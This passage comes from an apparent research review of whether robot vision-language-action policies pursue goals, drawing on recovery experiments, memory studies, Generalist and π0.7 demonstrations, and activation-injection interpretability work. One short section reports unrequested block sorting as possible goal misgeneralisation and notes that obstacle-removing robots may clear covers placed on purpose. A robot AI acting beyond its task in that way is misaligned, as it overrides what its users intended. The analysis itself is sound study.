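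π0.5 and Wall-X each recovered eight times, so the difference between their rates could easily be chance. Together they recovered in 16 of 65 opportunities, compared with 3 of 62 for the other policies, and that gap is less likely to be chance. The rates still do not cleanly measure the policies' relative ability to recover. The failures arose naturally, so each policy faced a different set of them, and a policy that fails less often may also fail in ways that are easier to correct. The number of opportunities also depended on judgement. ACT failed 53 trials, but Yu and Qiu counted only 31 opportunities for it to recover.

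Snack packing accounts for 11 of the 16 recoveries by π0.5 and Wall-X. A snack that the robot has just failed to pick up looks much like one it hasn't tried yet, so a restart is enough to explain many of these recoveries. The same explanation fits the repetition loops. If the scene looks the same after a miss, a policy that responds to the scene will repeat the movement that missed. This repetition is poor evidence of a goal, because the policy doesn't try another method.

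The policies could also have learned some of the recoveries from demonstrations that included corrections. Yu and Qiu have released their 400 demonstrations, so anyone can check them for operators' second attempts, but outsiders can't check all of the data used to train π0.5 before fine-tuning.

### Stuck with a closed gripper

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where policies performed 50 household tasks in simulation, came closer to ruling out corrections learned from demonstrations. Its 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations contain almost no recoveries, because whenever an operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) describe the winning entry, which they built on π0.5, in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*.

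One of its most common failures was to close the gripper on empty air and then get stuck. The training data hardly ever showed the robot opening its gripper from such a state. The team added a hand-written rule that fully opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the demonstrations. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks in which failed grasps were common. As with FoRe, the policy could often finish the task once something else had undone the failure.

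Stimulus-response control can explain both getting stuck after a missed grasp and moving an empty gripper to a bin, though the two behaviors look quite different. If the state after the miss resembles one from the demonstrations, the policy continues as the demonstration did. If it resembles none of them, the policy may freeze or move at random.

After training on all 50 tasks, the policy sometimes reopened the gripper without the rule or explicit training data for doing so. This was rare and had little effect on the overall success rate. The 50-task policy also showed other recoveries, such as picking up objects that had fallen, while policies trained on a single task showed none. Recovery therefore seems to have come from the variety of tasks. If the single-task policies also started from π0.5's weights, earlier training alone can't explain the recoveries.

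This is suggestive evidence that cloning can produce recoveries nobody demonstrated for the task at hand. It is weaker evidence that the policy pursues outcomes, because it may have learned the steps from the other 49 tasks. Opening the gripper near an object and picking things up are both common in household tasks, and a policy could reuse a response from one task at a similar-looking moment in another. Larchenko and colleagues did not report how often each kind of recovery happened, and they acknowledge that they put winning ahead of careful comparisons.

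### What a policy without memory cannot know

A policy needs some record of what has failed in order to change its method. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot beside a button. The robot's cameras may show the same view before it presses the button, after a failed press and after a successful one. It should press the button in the first case, press it differently in the second and move on in the third, but a policy that has only the current view must treat all three the same way.

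They also prove a limit on what such a policy can achieve. Suppose a task has $N$ steps in sequence, and each step has two possible methods, of which only one works. The policy has no way to tell in advance which it is, and the likelier method is right with probability $\rho$. If a failure leaves the policy's input unchanged, a deterministic policy makes the same choice on every retry, so

$$P(\text{success})\le\rho^{N}$$

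With $\rho=0.7$ and ten steps, the success rate cannot exceed about 2.8%, however many retries the robot gets. In a ten-step toy simulation of this problem, a simple policy with a memory of its progress and failures succeeded in 88.0% of runs. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed the failure records, it succeeded in 1.7%.

Real robots do not always meet these conditions. A miss may push the cup aside or leave the gripper closed, so a policy without memory can sometimes detect that something has gone wrong, but not how many times it has tried or which methods it used. Many VLAs also generate their movements from random noise, so they may try another method by chance. Larchenko and colleagues found that this randomness worked surprisingly well for searching, although the robot sometimes went over the same area repeatedly.

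*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compares π0 with and without a memory on a simulated task in which the robot has to insert two batteries in different orientations until a meter shows that the combination is right. After a failed test, the meter returns to rest and the image no longer shows what the robot tried. From that point, the policy without memory made a median of four further attempts and finished the task in 8 of 20 runs. The version with memory usually needed one more attempt and finished in 20 of 23.

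Memory helped less when there were more options. In one task, the robot had to find the correct order of three blocks. After a rejection, the policy with memory built and tested a new order in only 10 of 28 runs. In other runs, it failed to rearrange the blocks or tested the rejected order again.

The policy could have learned from its demonstrations to switch the batteries round after a failed test, even though this looks like a change of method. The task consists of trying one combination after another, so the demonstrations presumably showed people doing this.

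*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gave π0.6 a memory of recent camera frames and deliberately trained it to change its approach after a failure. The two test tasks, which π0.6 often failed, were picking up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height and opening fridges whose doors might open either way. When the policy missed the chopsticks, a person took over and demonstrated a better grasp. For the fridges, operators who didn't know how the door opened recorded their own failed pulls and then the successful one. The failed attempt stayed in the policy's memory during training. The policy learned from these demonstrations to adjust its grasp height or try the other side of the door after a failure. A version without memory, trained on the same corrections, often got stuck on one method.

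A text memory can have a similar effect. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes logs from a physical robot in which the model can output text saying that the object is not secured, followed by an instruction to reopen the gripper and try the grasp again, without a separate recovery controller. This responds to failure more directly than a restart does, though the robot may still use the same grasp. The paper concludes that more reliable recovery will require demonstrations of varied failures, which would also make the recoveries harder to distinguish from taught corrections.

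Developers can also build in a way for the robot to change its method after a failure. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) observe in *FAR* that simple retries often repeat the same mistake. Their method adjusts the policy after a failure to make the failed behaviour less likely, and adds small random variations to the next attempt. It improved on a standard imitation policy by an average of 17.6% in simulation and 11.7% on physical robots. The robot does change its behaviour because it failed, but the change comes from an added learning procedure, so the result is not evidence that cloning alone would produce it.

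### Editing the recorded past

In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which past events affect a policy's choices by editing the video it receives of what has happened so far. On the physical robot, this video covers up to a minute. At a chosen moment, they changed the earlier video, kept the current image, the instruction and the robot's position fixed, and compared what the policy did next. Comparing policies with and without memory shows that memory helps, but not which past events affect the policy's choices.

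In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up and place an object a set number of times. When Yin and colleagues blanked out the video of one completed pick, the policy described its current step as the third repetition instead of the fourth, and the robot made one pick too many. Blanking out video without a pick changed nothing. In another task, the robot had to remember which cover hid a red block. When the researchers replaced the footage of the covering with footage from another run, the policy chose the cover shown hiding the block in the new footage, whether that was the original cover or a different one. The training data contained no edited videos of either kind.

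These results rule out control by the current image alone, at least for this policy, but not stimulus-response control in a wider sense, because a policy could link a stretch of video to an action as well as a single image. The edits also concerned completed steps and visual clues, not failed grasps. On a physical robot, the policy could still identify the right covers after a failed grasp, so the miss didn't disrupt its memory of where the blocks were, but this doesn't show that it learned anything from the miss.

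An experimenter could test that with the same technique, by inserting footage of a pick in which the arm makes the whole movement but the object stays behind. The policy's count would go up if it were counting movements, but not if it were counting results. Footage of a failed grasp from the left could also test whether the policy then approaches from the right.

### A test for change of method

No published experiment seems to have ruled out both restarts and taught corrections. Such an experiment would need a policy with a memory and a task it can do in two ways, such as picking up a mug by the handle or by the rim. The demonstrations should show each grasp working the first time, and never one after the other on the same mug, so that the policy learns both grasps without any examples of switching between them.

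Confirming this would require searching every training recording for grippers that close on nothing and reopen, second approaches to the same object, and human corrections. The search would have to cover other tasks and any robot data used in pretraining, since the BEHAVIOR policy may have pieced together its recoveries from several tasks. VLAs with undisclosed training data can't be checked this way. The BEHAVIOR recordings would be a good place to start because the simulation rolled back the operators' failures.

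In simulation, the experimenter could then force failures by removing the friction from whichever part of the mug the policy grasps first, so that the grip slips while the other grasp would still work. After each slip, they would put the mug and the arm back where they were, so the current image would not show that the grasp had failed. Every policy would face the same kind of failure, unlike on the SO-101.

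Counting switches would not be enough, because a policy that chooses partly at random will sometimes switch by chance. Suppose it takes the handle in 70% of fresh trials and the rim in the rest, and ignores its failures. After a failed handle grasp, the chance that it tries the rim at least once in the next three attempts is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%, so most runs would appear to show a change of method.

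The test therefore needs a control in which the handle works. The robot lifts the mug by the handle several times, and the experimenter puts the mug and the arm back each time. The policy's memory then contains as many reaches for the handle as it would after repeated slips, and the main difference is whether the grip held. A policy that switches at random, or after any repetition, will switch equally often in both conditions. One that pursues the result should move to the rim more often after slips than after successful lifts. The control also deals with a problem Torne and colleagues found when they gave their policy a full list of its past instructions. Demonstrations rarely repeat an instruction, but a robot that keeps failing does, and the unfamiliar history made the policy perform worse.

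If a policy trained on audited data passed the test, stimulus-response control and target tracking would be weak explanations for the switch, especially if the result held for other objects and other pairs of methods. If the policy failed the test, the result would be harder to interpret. Every attempt in clean demonstrations works, so training doesn't teach the policy to use its memory of a failed attempt, even if it uses results to guide its actions in other ways.

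## Reaching the result by a route nobody demonstrated

If people have shown a robot how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, and the robot gets the block into the bowl by some other means, that is the strongest kind of behavioural evidence for outcome pursuit. A robot using trajectory replay would have no stored movement to run, and one using target tracking would reach the block but have no new way of moving it. Stimulus-response control is harder to exclude, because the policy may have learned the "new" movement from a similar scene in a recording of something else.

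The evidence is therefore limited by how well the experimenter knows the training data. This was already a problem for the winning BEHAVIOR entry, which had 10,000 demonstrations. It is a larger problem for Generalist's models, which provide the most striking examples of novel routes. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of recordings, which would take 57 years to watch without a break.

### A banana and a dustpan

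Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that takes in 30 seconds of video along with other sensor data. Generalist pretrained it for more than eight months on recordings of activities in homes, warehouses, factories and other places, and says it added no training objective to encourage improvisation. For one task, the company fine-tuned the model on five minutes of data showing people brushing a block into a bowl, then took the brush away and offered other objects without any verbal instructions.

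*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes the robot using a banana as a brush, holding it sideways against the table and pushing the blocks into the bowl a little at a time. When the robot was given a dustpan, it stopped sweeping and used its other hand to push the blocks onto the dustpan, then lifted it and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist says the robot did this in various ways across runs, and regards it as a larger departure from the demonstrations than using the banana as a brush.

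Sweeping with the banana is weak evidence that the policy pursues outcomes. A banana is long and fits in a gripper, so a policy that confused it with a brush, or whose movements did not depend on the object it held, would make the same sweep. In the dustpan run, the movement changed along with the tool, so visual similarity cannot explain it, but human habit can. People push things onto dustpans and tip them out, and recordings made in homes very probably include this. The robot's version differs from clearing up crumbs mainly in using a hand instead of a brush and a bowl instead of a bin.

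The robot could also have taken a simpler route by picking up the block and dropping it in the bowl. It was presumably able to, since Generalist fine-tuned other versions of GEN-1.5 to do exactly that. In the run Li describes, one hand was already touching the blocks, and the robot used it to push them onto the dustpan. A person might do the same, assuming the demonstrator wanted a tool used. But the detour suggests that the sight of the dustpan helped determine the movement, and that the policy was not simply choosing movements that would get the block into the bowl.

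### What a search of the recordings can miss

Generalist says that the fine-tuning data contain no examples of a dustpan being used this way and that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data do not either. It also shows the closest activities found by a nearest-neighbour language search over 1,891,392 scenes, and says they bear little resemblance to the task. Such a search ranks scenes by how closely their written descriptions match a description of the new behaviour, so it is a reasonable way to find other tasks with a block, a dustpan and a bowl, but a poor way to find scenes with the same movement.

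A recording described as "cleaning the kitchen" may include ten seconds with a dustpan that the description omits. A cook who pushes chopped onion onto the flat of a knife and tips it into a pan makes nearly the same sequence of contacts, but a description of the scene would not mention a dustpan or a block. Generalist does not say how detailed its descriptions are, or whether the 1,891,392 scenes are all of the pretraining data.

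A search by movement would be more convincing. It would look for any recording in which a small object slides onto a flat surface and someone then lifts and tilts the surface. If the search found nothing, the policy could still have put the sequence together from separate recordings of pushing, lifting and tipping, but it would have had to find the order by itself.

### Covered bowls and jar lids

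In another test, Generalist fine-tuned the model to put a block into a bowl, using a single gradient step (one adjustment of the network's weights) on five minutes of data. It then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper, which was not in that data. The robot removed the paper and put the block in. This is Generalist's best example, because the paper blocked the usual route and the robot had to remove it first. If the robot had only been tracking a target, it would have gone straight to the bowl and left the block on top of the paper.

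The robot sometimes put the paper back afterwards, which was unnecessary if the goal was only to get the block into the bowl. This looks more like the human routine of opening a container, putting something in and closing it, although a policy that also aimed to leave things as it found them would do the same. As a control, the paper could cover a second bowl that the robot didn't need. A policy that removes paper because it is in the way should leave that bowl covered, but one that habitually uncovers bowls might not.

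Generalist also fine-tuned the model to twist the lid off a jar with one hand, and the robot sometimes used two. The fine-tuning data didn't show this, but most people open jars with two hands, so the model had probably seen it in earlier training. The behavior would be better evidence of goal-directedness if the robot switched to two hands only when a lid was too stiff for one. In another example, a Lego brick stuck to the fingertips of one gripper and the robot pulled it off with the other. Some of Generalist's human recordings come from people holding a pair of grippers, and a brick could well have stuck to those too.

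According to Generalist, the model improvises more often when it has had fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because it stays closer to what it learned in pretraining. Ten steps change the weights by less than 0.15%. The new routes therefore seem to come from pretraining, and more practice at one method makes the others rarer. This doesn't show whether pretraining taught the model to understand what its actions achieve or gave it a large stock of human routines. In an earlier post, Generalist described the benefit of pretraining as a sense of what comes next in physical interactions, which fits either explanation.

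### Three ways to regrasp a washer

Generalist had reported similar behaviour in April 2026 for GEN-1, which packed car parts into kits. If something knocked a washer out of position in the gripper, the robot might set it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slit to shift its grip, or bring in its other hand. Generalist describes these behaviours as well outside the training distribution, and cites William James's criterion of reaching the same goal by different means.

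Romeo, however, climbs the wall because it is in his way, and Generalist doesn't say why the robot chose one method over another. If the choice depended on the angle of the washer, each method could be a separate learned response to a particular angle. An experimenter could test this by covering the slit. A policy that pursued a secure grip should then use the other two methods more often, even with the washer at an angle where the robot usually used the slit.

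GEN-1 is also a poor test of what imitation alone produces. Generalist used reinforcement learning and human guidance as well as pretraining, and describes the result as a system more than a model. The GEN-1.5 examples are more useful because Generalist attributes them to pretraining followed by brief fine-tuning on demonstrations.

### Videos without rates

Generalist reports success rates for GEN-1.5 on ten basic tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model succeeded in 59% of runs after one demonstration, with no change to its weights, and in 83% after ten gradient steps on about 50 demonstrations per task. Generalist gives no rates for the banana, the dustpan, the paper, the two-handed lids or GEN-1's washers. It shows these examples in selected videos and describes them with words such as "sometimes".

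Selection matters because robots run many times. Suppose a policy does something odd but useful by chance once in 500 runs. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row for one demonstration. Over that many runs, the probability of filming the lucky event at least once is

$$1-\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{1800}\approx 0.97$$

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the dustpan behavior, which took two hands and several steps in the right order, but it is more plausible for a washer that catches in a slit and ends up more securely held. It would also help to know how often each behavior occurred. Pursuit of an outcome would be a much better explanation if the robot removed the paper in nine runs out of ten than if it did so in one and dropped the block on the paper in the other nine.

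The tasks were selected too. Generalist acknowledged that not every task it tried with GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate, and the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asked what share of them did. The same question applies to the objects the company offered in place of the brush.

### The same task with a different body

π0.7 provides examples with measured success rates. Ai and colleagues collected recordings of putting shirts into a grocery bag on a small robot with two arms, where one arm held the bag open while the other put the shirt in. They then gave the task to a UR5e, a much larger industrial robot arm, working alone. π0.7 picked up the shirts and placed them in the bag with the one arm, and did significantly better than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6.

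Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although they had no laundry recordings from that robot. On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms better. Ai and colleagues regard both changes as strategies that the policy discovered for the new body.

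These results are hard to reconcile with trajectory replay, since the old movements would not fit the new arms. They are weaker evidence that the policy chose its movements for their outcomes. Without the holding arm, the bagging task is just picking something up and placing it somewhere, which is the most common thing robots do in training, so the policy may not have worked out that one arm was enough. A more revealing test would use a bag that falls shut unless something holds it open, because the robot would then have to prop it against an object or find some other solution.

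π0.7 may have used the vertical grasp because that was how it had learned to move that robot. The training data included other tasks on the paired UR5e arms, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and stacking plastic containers. The policy could have combined the order of the folds learned from one robot with the grasp usually used on another. Generated subgoal images also improved the folding, and Ai and colleagues say these images suggested suitable grasps.

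The π0.7 team compared the model's shirt folding with that of ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each teleoperator made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Average task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7, with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

With only 30 human attempts, a gap of a few points means little. (The 80.6% is slightly odd, since 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.) The comparison shows that π0.7 coped with an awkward robot about as well as skilled people did on their first tries. The operators had the goal of folding the shirt, but a policy can match their success rate without having that goal. A record of the operators' grasps would have been more informative. If people who were used to tilting the gripper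 also switched to a vertical approach, and did so only after the tilted one had failed, the experimenters could have looked for the same sequence in the policy's behavior.

### The air fryer

The dispute over what counts as new is clearest in π0.7's use of an air fryer. Ai and colleagues had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one. When they told the robot to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it completed only part of the task, after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

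The team searched at length for the source of this ability and found two of their own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some footage from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different kind of arm. They describe these episodes as quite different from what their robot did, and take the result as a sign that π0.7 can combine skills in new ways.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives a different account of the DROID footage, in which an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and places a bottle inside. This is very close to the sweet potato task. Apart from the object, the main differences are the robot, the kitchen and the final step of closing the drawer, which the other two episodes cover. On this evidence, the air fryer task is a poor example of a novel route and a better example of transfer between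 robots, which is useful but has less to do with goals.

Finding the two closing episodes also took luck, because their labels happened to mention an air fryer. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that it is very hard to trace where the model's knowledge comes from. She also recalls an early air fryer experiment whose success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. A failure can therefore reflect the wording of a request more than the policy's ability. A high success rate may also depend on a search for the right wording, which ought to be reported along with the rate.

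### Old movements in a new order

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may work mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations. They argue that this is the essence of generalising by combination, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new mixture of familiar parts.

Reusing old parts does not count against a policy's pursuing an outcome. The question of goals turns on how the policy selects those parts and puts them in order. A person supplied the order when coaching π0.7 through the air fryer task, and the robot did not finish when the policy had to supply the order itself.

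Generalist gave its model GEN-1.5 two separate demonstrations, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot performed the two tasks in sequence, connecting them with movements that neither demonstration contained, such as changing its grip. It also copied demonstrations recorded entirely in simulation, using a different hand and with objects in new places. Trajectory replay can't explain either result. But the experimenter chose the two tasks, and moving from the end of one to the start of the next requires little more than locating the next object.

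The paper-covered bowl is stronger evidence, because nobody told the robot to uncover the bowl first. But people so often open things before filling them that the policy could have learned the order as a single routine. To separate choice from habit, an experimenter needs situations in which the habit fails. For example, the experimenter could give the robot a dustpan with holes big enough for the block to fall through, as long as the robot could also push the block along the table with the dustpan's edge. A policy that follows the human routine would scoop up the block and lose it, while one that chooses actions by their results should push the block if it can see that the holes are too big.

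A similar test for visual similarity could give the robot a choice between a brush-shaped strip of limp cloth and a rigid wooden cube. The cloth looks more like the brush from the demonstrations, but only the cube can push a block. Generalist replaced the brush with one object at a time, so its examples don't show how the model would choose between tools.

### Sorting that nobody asked for

Some versions of GEN-1.5 that Generalist had fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category. Generalist calls this a tendency to organise. The behaviour may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, with the policy working towards a tidy table instead of a block in a bowl.

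The sorting may also be a strong habit. People often put similar things together, so a model trained on human activity would predict that the next red block goes with the other red ones. The task was also ambiguous, because a demonstration with one block and one bowl doesn't show what to do with several of each, and sorting is a sensible guess.

The explanations imply different behavior after a disturbance. Suppose the robot has finished sorting and the experimenter moves a red block into the blue bowl. A policy whose goal is a sorted table should take the block out and return it to the other red ones, even if the red bowl is now covered. A policy that has learned only to put loose blocks with similar blocks may ignore it, because the block is no longer loose. If the table is already sorted at the start, the first policy should do nothing.

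Unrequested behaviour can cause trouble whether the robot acts from habit or to reach a result. In its April post, Generalist listed shaking a bag to settle an object, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for falling objects among GEN-1's improvisations. It said that emergent behaviours can be a strength but are at times a liability, and argued that success depends on what the user wants, including what the robot should not do. A robot that removes whatever blocks its task will also remove covers and barriers that were put there on purpose, such as paper that someone might lay over a bowl to keep flies off the food.

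### What a controlled study would need

In a controlled study, the developer would choose one method of reaching the result, such as scooping with a flat tool, and train a model without any recording that might show it, including the one of the cook with the knife. This is more reliable than searching the recordings for the method, because the developer can remove every doubtful case. A second model, trained with the same number of recordings removed at random, would show whether a loss of ability came from the missing method or from having less data. Ai and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they removed the most varied fifth of their robot data. Repeating eight months of pretraining would be expensive, so the study may have to use a smaller model.

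The next requirement is to close the usual route and leave another one open. Suppose the robot has learned to sweep a block across a table to a marked square, and a flat tray lies within reach. The experimenter puts a low fence in front of the square. In the control runs, the fence has a gap wide enough for the block, so the scene looks almost the same but sweeping still works.

| What guides the policy | Solid fence | Fence with a gap |
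|---|---|---|
| The taught sweep | Sweeps the block into the fence | Sweeps as before, and may miss the gap |
| The position of the square | Pushes the block against the fence | Pushes towards the square, and may miss the gap |
| The sight of a tray or a fence | Lifts the block over on the tray | Lifts the block over on the tray |
| The result | Lifts the block over on the tray | Sweeps through the gap, or lifts if that is as easy |

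The evidence is the difference between the two columns, because a policy that lifts the block equally often in both may only be responding to the tray. The experimenter would also have to check beforehand that the robot can see the gap, steer a block through it and lift the tray, since otherwise a failure would not be evidence about its goal. Because scooping is held out of the training data, this check must not teach the robot to scoop, so it could practise with an empty tray. Picking the block up with the gripper would also be a valid solution, unless the block is too wide.

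Finally, the experimenters should fix the number of runs, the wording of any instruction and the definition of each route before they start, and publish the results of every run, including the failures. Someone who does not know the purpose of the study could classify the movements from video.

Outside researchers may soon be able to do part of this. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that Generalist and Physical Intelligence both opened waiting lists on 13 October 2026 for access to their best models over the internet. Physical Intelligence lets users upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. With that access, researchers could build the fence and count the runs, but only the developer can hold a method out of pretraining.

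## What interventions inside the network show

A robot arm that closes its gripper where a bottle used to stand may have failed to find the bottle in the image, or may have found it and gone to the old place anyway. These failures look the same on video but should differ inside the network, because only in the second case would some internal signal encode the bottle's new position. Internal evidence also bears more directly on goals for those who, like Okasha, think a goal is an inner state that helps cause behaviour.

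Researchers look for such signals in two ways, both of which use the network's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next layer. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict something from the activations, such as the height of the gripper. An *intervention* changes the activations while the robot is running, to see whether the robot's behavior changes.

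A successful probe shows that information is present, but the policy may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) probed the last layer of π0.5's action expert, the part that produces the movement. They could tell which of four tasks the robot was doing 71.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then took the 20 of the layer's 1,024 numbers that best distinguished the tasks and replaced them with their values from a different task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its original task in every run, and in a fourth pair it did so in 67% of runs. Replacing all 1,024 numbers made it fail every time in four of the five pairs, so the 20 numbers that best identified the task were not enough to determine it.

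A policy's layers can also contain information about an instruction that doesn't control what the robot does. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 runs, although probes of its late layers could distinguish different kinds of prompt with more than 99% accuracy.

### Retrieving movements from a table

Diffusion policies are imitation policies that start from random noise and refine it into a movement, much as flow matching does. They typically have more than 100 million parameters but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They work best when they have overfitted, predicting their own training data very well and other demonstrations badly. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a policy has in effect memorised a table, matching the current image to the nearest training image and outputting the movement that followed in the recording.

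To test this, they trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. The cup was in a different place each time, but never in a square in the middle of the table. They then put the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly across the square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions. In the most extreme test, they replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

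They scored each output by how closely it copied a recording:

$$S=1-\frac{d(a,r_1)}{d(r_1,r_2)}$$

- $a$ is the movement that the policy produced.
- $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the closest and second-closest movements in the training data.
- $d$ is the average distance between matching points of two movements.

An exact copy scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy's output closely matched one of the four nearest recordings. A policy that had learned to reach for a cup anywhere should have produced in-between movements. The score stayed close to 1 when He and colleagues added distractions, and even the cat and dog pictures produced a recorded movement. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to reproduce the same one or two recordings.

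He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table of recorded movements. A small network converts the current images into a code, and the robot executes the movement whose code is most similar. With the cup in familiar positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time, while a cruder table that compared images pixel by pixel succeeded in 63.3% of runs. The table took about 0.009 seconds per query and the diffusion policy about 2.65. This shows that a table is enough for the task, but not that the diffusion policy contains one. Better evidence for that is that the policy copied recorded movements even where a slightly different movement would have suited the cup better.

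Such a policy is pure stimulus-response control. It differs from trajectory replay because it observes the scene again after each chunk and can then switch to a different recording.

He and colleagues did not test a VLA, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may start to generalise. Their example is a network that learned to generate points on the outline of a star. Given 20 example points, it reproduced only those points, but given 100,000 it filled in the whole outline. A VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO falls between these cases, since it has 50 demonstrations of each task but much earlier training. The LIBERO policies that grasped at the empty spot where the salad dressing had stood behaved much as a lookup table would. π0.7, however, folded shirts with arms for which its developers had no laundry recordings, so it had no complete movement to retrieve. A lookup table is a plausible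 description of some narrowly fine-tuned VLAs but a poor one of VLAs with broad training. Anyone with a VLA's fine-tuning data could check whether the VLA behaves like a lookup table by moving an object in small steps and computing the same score.

### Playing back one task during another

Grant and colleagues used *activation injection* on five VLAs in simulation. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, gave it a second task, and replaced its activations at every step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would apply that concept to the current scene, while one that replayed coordinates would follow its old path.

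π0.5 moved more like the first task than the second in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and completed the second task in only 2.6%. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size produced movements that resembled the first task about half the time, as chance would. A comparison of the whole path's shape gave somewhat lower figures for π0.5, such as 90.7% in LIBERO-Goal. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies have learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

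They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning it on 335 teleoperated episodes of seven tasks. When they told the robot to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected activations recorded while it stacked blocks, it stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. When they told it to stack blocks but injected activations from the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. When they moved the injected task's object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, the gripper closed at the recorded position in all 50 runs. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

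The numbers make these results look like stronger evidence about goals than they are, because overwriting the last layers would also make a goal-directed system replay its earlier movements. Suppose someone recorded the nerve signals sent to a person's arm as that person picked up a cup, then moved the cup and forced the same signals into the arm. The hand would close where the cup had been, even if the person still wanted to pick it up.

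An appendix to the paper shows how closely this comparison fits. With the late layers overwritten, the movement that π0.5 produces is

$$a_{\text{new}}=a_{\text{rec}}+(\epsilon_{\text{new}}-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

- $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the movement from the recorded run.
- $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ are the random noise from which flow matching started in the new run and in the recorded one.

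The formula doesn't include the current image or the current instruction. On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues reused the recorded noise, so the term in brackets was zero and the policy's output was the recorded movement. The arm would have gone to the recorded position regardless of what made the policy go there the first time. The formula also explains why injection redirected π0.5 in 54 of 54 runs each time, whether they had fine-tuned it on 168, 512 or 1,693 episodes.

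SmolVLA's lower rate, 52.1%, is not good evidence that it is more flexible. That figure combines injections into SmolVLA's action expert, which redirected the policy 78.6% of the time, with injections into its vision-language model, which did so 25.6% of the time. The injections also replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so some of the original signal survived.

The control runs on the physical arm are more informative because, without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object in its new position. This is evidence that the policy tracks its target, at least over 10 to 15 cm, and that its own movements are not always tied to fixed coordinates.

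An intervention in an early layer leaves more of the computation to the policy. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words and added one fixed pattern of numbers to the activations at those words, near the start of the vision-language model. They computed the pattern by comparing runs with the real instruction to runs with the filler. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 for the filler alone and 139 for the real instruction. A pattern taken from a different task produced only two successes.

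The pattern contains no recorded movement, so the policy had to generate the movement from its visual input. Grant and colleagues describe this as restoring the policy's goal, and the pattern causes the robot to do one task rather than another. But the pattern came from runs in the same scene, with the objects in their usual places, so it could represent a result, an object to go to, or a familiar routine.

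### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, came closer to separating these possibilities. They ran six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In each task's demonstrations, the requested object is always in about the same spot. They first swapped its position with another object's without changing the instruction. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the usual spot in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the requested object. π0.5 closed it at the usual spot in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested object in 42.

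Either of two shortcuts could send the arm to the old spot. With a *scene shortcut*, the policy recognises the scene and moves the arm where the scene's usual task requires. With an *instruction shortcut*, the policy moves the arm to wherever the named object stood in training. To tell them apart, the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object, choosing requests for which the scene's usual target, the requested object and that object's training position were in three separate places.

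| Policy | Episodes | Closed at the scene's usual target | Closed at the requested object's training place | Closed on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

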